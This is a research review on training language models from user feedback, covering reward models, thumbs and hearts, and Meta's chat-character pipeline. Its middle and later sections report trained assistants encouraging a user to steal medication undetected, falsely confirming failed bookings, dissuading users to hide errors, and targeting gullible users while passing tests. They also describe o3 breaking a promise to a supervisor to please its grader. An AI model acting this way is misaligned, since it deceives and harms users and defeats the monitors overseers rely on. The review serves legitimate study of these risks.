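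In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to train the reward model itself on user feedback. They also found little praise. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, about 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

An open model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. When the evidence was weak, the model had to choose neutral. A relevant follow-up question counted as positive engagement, on the assumption that a user who asks for more found the last answer useful.

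Peng and colleagues then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they came within two turns of a positive message and closely resembled it in meaning, which added about 12,300 examples. They also used the sorting model to find users who complained because the assistant had rightly refused a harmful request, and this corrected 572 labels. Finally, they discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

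The four remaining levels became grades $y$ from 1 to 4. Instead of predicting a grade directly, the reward model answers three yes-or-no questions about a reply: how likely is the grade to be above 1, above 2 and above 3? Training penalises each wrong answer in the way a classifier would, and the score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. This method keeps the order of the grades without assuming that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it also puts replies to different prompts on the same scale.

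The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had mixed results against eight conventional reward models, two of which had 70 billion. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct reply when the wrong one has a more attractive style. The best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older general test, WildReward scored 86.0% and the best competitor 95.1%. It also trailed on a test of which replies people prefer, at 62.5% against 64.6%. This pattern is favourable, and slightly surprising for a model trained on users' reactions. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would train the reward model to disregard length.

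They then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote eight replies to each training prompt, and the replies with the highest and lowest scores formed a pair for DPO. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the replies. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, its score rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, compared with 86.7% for ArmoRM.

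The 572 corrected refusals, about 0.3% of the examples, show how fragile such a dataset can be. Without the correction, a smaller WildReward model's accuracy at choosing a refusal over a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at choosing the helpful answer to an ordinary request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It had apparently learned to score refusals low whatever the request. Peng and colleagues found the error because they looked for it in a sample of 200 messages.

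### Learning from hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that uses no reward model. The method relies on the fact that a model can often identify what was wrong with its reply once it has read the user's response.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The assistant answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user objects that she wanted only one word. The model now goes back over its own reply with the objection included in the prompt, and computes how likely it would be to write each word this time. For each piece of text $y_i$, given the conversation $x$ and the user's next message $o$, the training signal is

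$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

If the objection lowers the probability of a word in the explanation from 0.60 to 0.15, then $A_i$ is −1.39 and training makes that word less likely. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.90, then $A_i$ is 0.12 and training makes "yes" more likely. A complaint can therefore correct part of a reply and leave the rest alone, which a single thumbs-down cannot do. An irrelevant next message should barely change the probabilities, so the model should learn little from it.

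Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, where a program checks whether replies follow instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding requests. These gains are modest, but they did not require anyone to label the conversations.

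They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method amounts to maximising the reward of the user in the conversation. This is desirable if she is a good judge. The prompt instructs the model to let her message guide the answer, so a mistaken objection would tend to push the answer toward her mistake.

### The dispute over noise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, judged users' messages much less useful for training models. They were following up research by Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, who had trained models towards replies that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints.

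Praise was sometimes a poor guide. Besides WildChat, Liu and colleagues studied LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare chatbots. Some users there praised a model for going along with their attempts to talk it out of its safety rules, so the main experiments used complaints.

For each request where the user had complained about the original reply, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new reply from scratch and another using the original reply and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. On LMSYS, the reply that used the complaint won only 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request. The lower figure is partly to be expected, because complaints often add a wish that the original request did not mention.

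Liu and colleagues next trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new replies of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. These are the scores for the WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
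| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training data, the one that used the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

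Some of the noise probably came from GPT-4o-mini's labeling rather than from the users. When Liu and colleagues checked its labels against their own on complete conversations, only 61% of the messages it had flagged were actually feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and the judging is at fault. To get answers with known faults, they took 500 difficult requests with answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash plant a small error in each answer, in four different ways. Gemini might swap a cause with its effect, or delete the condition from a database command so that the command erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. It also wrote the short message that a user who noticed the error might send. Two models then tried to repair each answer, with and without that message,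 and a stronger model that knew the error checked whether they had fixed it.

Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 80.8%, though the paper's main text gives 42.7% and 77.9%. Even telling the models only that their answer was wrong raised the rate by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved the user's complaint in 70% of cases when it wasn't shown the complaint and in 89% when it was. For Qwen, the figures were 26% and 53%. Yet when the stronger model compared Gemini's two revisions without being shown the complaint, it chose the one made without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one made with feedback 32.5% of the time.

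In 215 real cases, only the revision made with feedback had resolved Gemini's problem, yet the judge picked that revision just 34% of the time. With the planted errors, it did so in 54.6% of such cases. Revisions made without feedback more often improved tone and formatting, which the judge rewarded while missing the fault. This failure is plausible because a model that could not find an error on its own is also likely to overlook it when judging. In 2024, Shi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 often preferred replies that ignored the user's wishes unless it received those wishes as a checklist.

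The planted errors are convincing evidence that accurate feedback contains information a model lacks. The evidence from real users is weaker, because the check was whether a revision did what the user had asked, which doesn't show that the user was right. A human annotator also agreed poorly with the automatic verdicts. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

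A complaint can also apply only to the person who made it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement, not pointing out a fault in the recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of the real feedback that Gemini classified as something that should apply to all users who asked the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a central problem for training, since one message may call for several changes that each belong in different situations, or for no lasting change.

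The reply does not fully answer Liu and colleagues, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model. Blind judges could explain why feedback lost the direct comparisons, but they are a less natural explanation for the training results, where scores from the same GPT-4 judge rose on short questions and fell on complex ones. Tests with an answer key or an automatic check avoid this problem, and the methods of Peng and Kleine Buening produced small gains on them. These results suggest that complaints contain real information, but that training methods so far recover only some of it.

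If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about judges, RLHI's filter may remove corrections that only the user could have supplied, because it discards rewrites that the reward model scores below the original.

None of these training experiments tests the claim that fixed datasets go stale, because WildChat is itself a fixed dataset of conversations with older models. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, as the model behind Cursor's code suggestions does, but they did not test this.

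### What the user has to know

In all these methods, a complaint is useful because the user has noticed something wrong. The most impressive results often come from experiments that guarantee the user has noticed. Gemini planted the errors itself and then wrote the simulated complaints about them. Jin and colleagues raised Llama's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8% with simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution, which human annotators had already marked.

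Real users can easily tell when an answer is too long, ignores their instructions or is missing the table they wanted. They are much less able to judge whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is safe, and may have asked because they didn't know. If a user accepts a wrong answer and asks an interested follow-up question, WildReward would count the exchange as an example of positive engagement. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated customer service in which customers could not see whether the agent had completed the task. In 80% of the examples the model learned from, it had failed and the customer had thanked it.

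## The case against rewarding models for user approval

A model trained on undeserved thanks, like those of Kongsilp's simulated customers, learns to repeat its failure. Researchers who oppose rewarding approval expect such errors to get worse as training gets more effective, because a reply also affects the person who judges it. Micah Carroll of UC Berkeley explained in a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that a system optimised for human feedback has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary".

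### The incentive to influence the judge

A reply can earn a user's thumbs-up by doing the job well, but also by flattering the user, hiding a failure, or persuading them that a poor answer is good. The rating is the same in each case, so training reinforces whichever behaviour earned it. The model therefore helps produce the evidence in its own favour, as the typhoid doctor did when he infected the patients he had predicted would fall ill.

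This can happen without the model intending anything. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. Let $z$ be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 for any other, and let $w$ be a reply's chance of a thumbs-up. If each round of training makes replies more common in proportion to their approval, the share of flattering replies changes by

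$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose that half of a model's replies flatter the user, and that users give a thumbs-up to 60% of these and 50% of the rest. Suppose also that each round of training reproduces replies in proportion to their approval. The increase in the share of flattering replies is then the covariance between flattery and approval, 0.025, divided by the average approval rate, 0.55. This raises the share from 50% to about 54.5% in one round, and it reaches 86% after ten. If only 1% of replies flatter at the start, the share is still just 6% after ten rounds, but 71% after thirty.

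If none of the model's replies are flattering at the start, the share of flattering replies stays at zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same pattern in a simple simulation. A trait that correlated with the reward became more common even though the reward function ignored it, but only if some of the model's outputs already showed the trait.

### Training on simulated thumbs

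Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from approval when some of its users are easy to influence. They simulated the users with language models and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained Meta model, as the assistant.

After each conversation, a second model rated the replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

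Thumbs do not come in pairs, so they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made a reply, compared with a frozen earlier copy of the model, and let $z_0$ be the average of $r$ over the model's own replies. Leaving out the weights that balance the two groups, the losses are

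$$\text{thumbs-up: } 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) \qquad \text{thumbs-down: } 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)$$

Both start at 0.5. Training lowers them by making approved replies more likely than the average reply and disapproved replies less likely. The name comes from Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which here is $z_0$.

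The experiment had four settings with about 128,000 opening situations between them. In "therapy-talk", users describe a destructive habit, such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and respond well to encouragement. The trained assistant encouraged them. When one user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, wondered about taking medication from work to sell, the assistant called her plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory closely so that nobody would notice. In "political-questions", the assistant guessed each user's politics from the wording of the question. It agreed with users fairly often before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly even with extreme views.

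In "booking-assistance", a user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking tool always returns an error that the user cannot see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the user should book at all.

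In the "action-advice" simulation, simulated users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. Another model estimated how likely they were to go ahead after reading the assistant's advice. Those who went ahead had a good time and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk.

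These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. That surprised the researchers, because before training the assistant had almost always behaved well in most of the settings, and KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces.

### Why two per cent of users is enough

Most people who struggle with gambling would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users, whose notes on file suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The other users, whose notes described them as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while advising everyone else sensibly. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they made up a much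 larger share.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a harmful reply raises the rating by 2 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 5 points with anyone else. If the model thinks there is a probability $q$ that the user is gameable, a harmful reply pays when

$$2q > 5(1 - q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

A model that cannot distinguish between users has to treat each one as having a 2% chance of being gameable. Giving everyone harmful replies would lower its average rating by 4.86 points, so training would eliminate such replies. A model that can distinguish between users can give harmful replies only to the gameable 2%, which raises its average rating by 0.04 points. It can behave well with the other 98% without lowering its rating, because those users reward good conduct. An A/B test that compared average ratings would probably miss so small a change,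 and if it detected the change, it would favor the harmful version.

In a blog post with the same title, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If 10 million people rate an assistant's replies and 2% of them are gameable, the assistant can learn from 200,000 gameable users.

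The model can also tell the groups apart from very slight cues. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were gameable, and the only sign was that their notes suggested their favourite colour was red rather than blue. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility, possibly because a note calling someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so only the rest of the conversation could reveal the difference. The assistant still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but now also in 20% of those with the other users.

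Annotators can be fooled too, and Williams and colleagues expect models to exploit annotators' weaknesses. But a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so only tricks that work on annotators in general will be rewarded. This is probably the best argument for preferring paid annotators' judgments to users' reactions, and it holds even if annotators are no wiser than users.

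Rewarding approval may also make personalisation riskier. A model can use a profile to give short answers to people who like them, but it can also use one to identify people who want agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to elicit agreement, each matched to an invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Nobody had trained the models to exploit these users, so the result concerns the effect of the profile alone. Training on approval would add a reward for using the profile to decide when to agree.

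### Repairs that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data from two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies into every round of training. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings. It made little difference in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. A likely reason is that the safety data hardly conflicts with the user feedback. A model can learn both to refuse dangerous requests in general and to encourage a gullible gambler, if the examples of each come from recognisably different situations.

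The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before the assistant could learn from them. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a low cut-off. In another version, they used vetoed conversations as extra thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version removed it reliably.

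In therapy-talk, the filter recognised most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still got worse. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost everything the assistant produced. The researchers think that among the replies mild enough to pass the filter, slightly more encouraging ones had higher ratings, and that the assistant learned this trend and carried it beyond anything in its training data. If this explanation is right, a developer would have to do more than delete harmful examples. They would also have to make sure that ratings do not rise steadily towards the harmful end of the acceptable range, which is much harder to check.

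The filter failed differently in booking-assistance. It stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini let these conversations through, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. Users with a nonexistent ticket will find out by the time they reach the airport, but those who decide to stay at home because of the weather may never discover that the booking tool was broken. The filter therefore left in place the deception that users were less likely to notice and could hardly complain about.

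### Why standard tests missed the change

A developer might try to catch such a model before release with public tests. Williams and colleagues ran their model through two such tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity. In the first sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is", to see whether the remark changes its accuracy. In the second, it comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, to see whether its comments become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences.

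Even when all the users were gameable, training often did not change the test scores. In action-advice, sycophancy on the tests fell as the harmful behaviour increased. When 2% of the therapy-talk users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training. Models given extra safety data scored better than the original model, but those trained on therapy-talk were still harmful. A developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the extra data had fixed the problem.

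The tests contain quiz questions and poems but no gullible users who want permission to gamble, so a model that has learned to behave badly only with such users should pass. The learned behaviour was not always that narrow. The model trained on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings, but the tests did not cover that situation either.

A reader of the blog post asked about adding signs of a gameable user to the tests, and the researchers guessed that the scores would then be much worse. An outside evaluator would have to know which signs to add, though, and would be unlikely to think of favourite colours. The developer has the training conversations and can have another model inspect them. GPT-4o-mini found the open encouragement in therapy-talk this way, but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

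Reading the model's reasoning did not help much more. When the researchers had a trained assistant think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The assistant recommended the drug anyway, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". A monitor looking for stated plans to hurt people would find few.

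### How much can simulated users prove?

An obvious objection is that the experiment assumes its conclusion, since the researchers created users who reward harmful replies and the model learned to give them. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially the booking tool that always fails and the risky choices that always turn out well. They say they wanted to show what can happen in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does.

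The 2% result answers much of the complaint, because only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the gameable ones for the argument to hold. Williams and colleagues give reasons to expect such a minority. Some people like replies that confirm their views, some rate an answer before its harms appear, and a few deliberately reward bad behaviour. In the booking setting, even users who are not gullible can be fooled if they cannot see the error. A tool that fails one time in fifty would probably be enough to cause the problem there too, because the error message is as clear a cue to the model as any note about a user's character.

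Real users might still punish bad advice more consistently than the simulated ones. The researchers decided against testing this directly because releasing increasingly manipulative models to vulnerable people would be costly and ethically doubtful. They point instead to work by Wen and colleagues, who found with real evaluators that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something terrible came from some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. There are few such cases, and no comparison with similar apps that train differently, so they are only grounds for suspecting that the training was responsible.

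Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, but Williams and colleagues repeated the training with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased substantially in those too. They expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, because they attribute it to the feedback rather than the algorithm. Their evidence for this is thin, since training became unstable when they tried to optimise over conversations of up to ten turns, and it produced no more harm than optimising over one or two. A more capable model might also have learned its safety training more thoroughly.

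### Larger models and their graders

Later work on a much stronger model gives some support to the prediction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They asked whether the model was learning to do what its developers and users wanted, or to do whatever was rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They call the second tendency reward-seeking.

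A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to satisfy users behave the same as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two tendencies by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the style it was taught the grader prefers much more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader.

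The method depends on the grader and users having conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preference at a time, and models often assumed that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please users.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the preferences changed much less over the run. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*,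 the full paper:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested it while it held that belief would have seen a 9% failure rate and been reassured.

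Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader penalises in a particular situation. One of the failed repairs fits this pattern, since the booking assistant stopped lying but began dissuading users instead, though nobody tested whether it had any concept of a grader. *Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, whereas a habit specific to one task is not. Training on feedback from millions of users would be very varied.

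Nobody has yet tested whether these findings apply to user approval. The experiments used coding tasks and automated graders, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they measured. They suggest that a chat model may rely on rough rules about what satisfies users without reasoning about a grader. In their documents, the grader rewarded something other than what users wanted. If the reward comes from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the users are the grader, and the conflict is between what a user will approve of and what is good for her.

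### What real ratings reward

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines that conflict in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another model screened them for cases in which Claude might be distorting someone's beliefs, making moral judgments on their behalf, or taking over personal decisions. Examples include confirming a user's theory that relatives and intelligence agencies are spying on him, or writing a break-up message for a user to send word for word.

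Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or moral judgments, and many of these people expressed regret. Users evidently give fewer thumbs-up once they recognise harm, but people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it.

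The comparison is limited because users gave a thumbs up or down to whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who want reassurance may simply be generous raters. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, about 0.08% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 0.3% showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Both rates are well below the 2% of gameable users in the simulation, but in an assistant's 100 million conversations a day, they would amount to about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

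Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared users with paid judges more directly, using pairs of replies to messages that contained a claim. They took the percentage of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 8.6 points for voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, 10.6 points for crowdworkers in an Anthropic dataset, and 1.5 points for annotators from five countries in the Community Alignment dataset. By this measure, users favored agreement no more than some paid workers did.

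The difference appeared when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, where the margin rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 for the crowdworkers and −2.3 for Community Alignment. Higher stakes also increased the preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena voters but reduced it among the crowdworkers. The three groups judged different conversations under different instructions, so the difference between users and paid workers cannot explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that people judge an argument less impartially when it is their own.

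None of these studies trained a model on approval from real users and then measured the harm. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the closest public case, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of its reward signals.

Some evidence also suggests that approval is blamed too much for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage in the training of three open models. After learning from example replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

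A developer who removes approval from the reward should therefore still expect a sycophantic model, unless the example replies change as well. But these models learned from fixed, public datasets, not from repeated rounds of feedback from their own users, which is where the incentive argument predicts the damage. The finding also removes one possible obstacle to that damage, because a trait can spread through training only if some of the model's replies already show it, and some replies are flattering from the start.

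## The case for using user signals to select and monitor, not as the reward

On the middle view, users' reactions carry information about a model but become unreliable once training pushes the model hard to produce them. The reward should therefore come from annotators' judgments, and user signals should help developers choose training examples and check new versions.

Meta's work with heart reactions supports using user signals to select and monitor models, but not as the reward. Han and colleagues took ten versions of Meta's assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, and scored their replies to 10,000 prompts with the heart predictor. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rates in live A/B tests, so a developer could use the predictor to spot, before release, a version that users would like less. When the predictor was part of the reward, at the heavier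 of the two weights, hearts rose by 28%. But the average helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the model began to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

### How Meta trained its chat characters

The most detailed account of the middle view in practice is the CharacterFlywheel report of March 2026. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. They wanted to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and at what length people chatted with the characters. No algorithm can train directly on engagement, because it is measured over a week of someone's behaviour, while training needs a score for each reply.

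Annotators' preferences supplied most of that score. The annotators read conversations or chatted with a character, then chose the more engaging of two replies. The team discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis so that the reward model could not rely on those differences. The team gave users' reactions a secondary role because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas it could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

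The team built predictors for five user reactions: writing again within ten minutes, sending a heart, pressing thumbs-up, pressing thumbs-down, and giving written feedback on a reply. Only the predictors for writing again and thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep, and the team used them only in rejection sampling.

Meta's method, usually called rejection sampling, turns the best-scoring of several candidate replies into a training example. For each version, the team rebuilt the set of examples from recent conversations and first trained the chat model to imitate them. It then used a small round of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning with a score based on the annotators' preferences.

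Rejection sampling limits how far a misleading score can move the model. Choosing the best of eight replies cannot make any reply more than eight times as likely, so a strange reply that the model would write once in a million attempts stays rare. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced.

That protection weakens if a developer repeats the selection many times. When Han and colleagues trained a model on hearts, they also chose the best of four replies and updated the model towards it, but they did this for around 10,000 steps. Selecting with user signals is safer than using them as the reward mainly because developers optimise less between checks.

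### Four wrong lessons in a thumbs-up

In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still found four biases that a model could exploit, so they judged these predictors unsuitable as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Ratings often come late. Suppose a user asks for help planning a party, and the assistant asks how many guests are coming. She answers, gets a plan and presses thumbs-up. The question made the plan better, but only the plan is rated. As a result, Meta's thumbs-up predictors favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and a model trained on them would learn to guess what people want instead of asking. Similarly, in the experiment with hearts, both versions trained to earn them ended their replies with a question about half as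 often as the baseline did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their work on complaints, which treats each complaint as a comment on the latest reply even though users sometimes mean an earlier one.

People also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of flattery and phrases such as "have a good night". A model trained on this feedback can wrongly learn that pleasantries earn approval. In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline model's replies, but in 2.8% of replies from the version trained most heavily on hearts. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell after every message.

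Approval rates differ by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 3% of role-play replies and 1% of image replies, and each makes up half of the traffic. A predictor that only recognises role-play would score an approved reply above an unapproved one about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, without measuring the quality of either. If this predictor were used as the reward, the chat model would learn to steer conversations towards romance as a substitute for writing well.

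This bias may have inflated the accuracy of the heart predictor, which ranked a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. Han and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy fell by only 3% when it learned from single ratings instead of pairs. But they made the single ratings by randomly keeping one reply from each pair in a public dataset, so approved and rejected replies were about equally common for every kind of request. This removed the problem that Meta later found in real traffic.

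The last bias comes from the user's mood. Someone who has just enjoyed a funny exchange may approve of whatever comes next. Meta's predictors gave too much weight to signs of satisfaction in earlier messages and too little to the reply itself, so they could rate a reply highly because the conversation was already going well.

A user's mood and activity are the same for every candidate reply to a given message, so their effects largely cancel out when training compares those candidates. They still matter if training examples come only from conversations that pass a fixed threshold. A preference for farewells or long answers does not cancel out, because the candidates differ in those respects.

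The other signal that Meta kept, whether the user continues, has a different weakness, because people also keep talking when they are arguing. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that optimising a chatbot for signals based on conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while optimising for signals based on sentiment or reactions tended to produce fewer.

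### What went wrong with version 12

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions released after the launch as improvements, based on seven-day A/B tests. Gains reached up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all).

Before each release, the team also calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. It calculated one win rate from conversations with the public and another from internal conversations, held by people such as Meta's researchers and contractors. The table shows both win rates with 95% confidence intervals, rounded to be symmetrical.

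| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, public (%) | Win rate, internal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | 3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | 4.5 ± 1.0 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
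| 14 | 8.8 ± 2.4 | 11.2 ± 4.0 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
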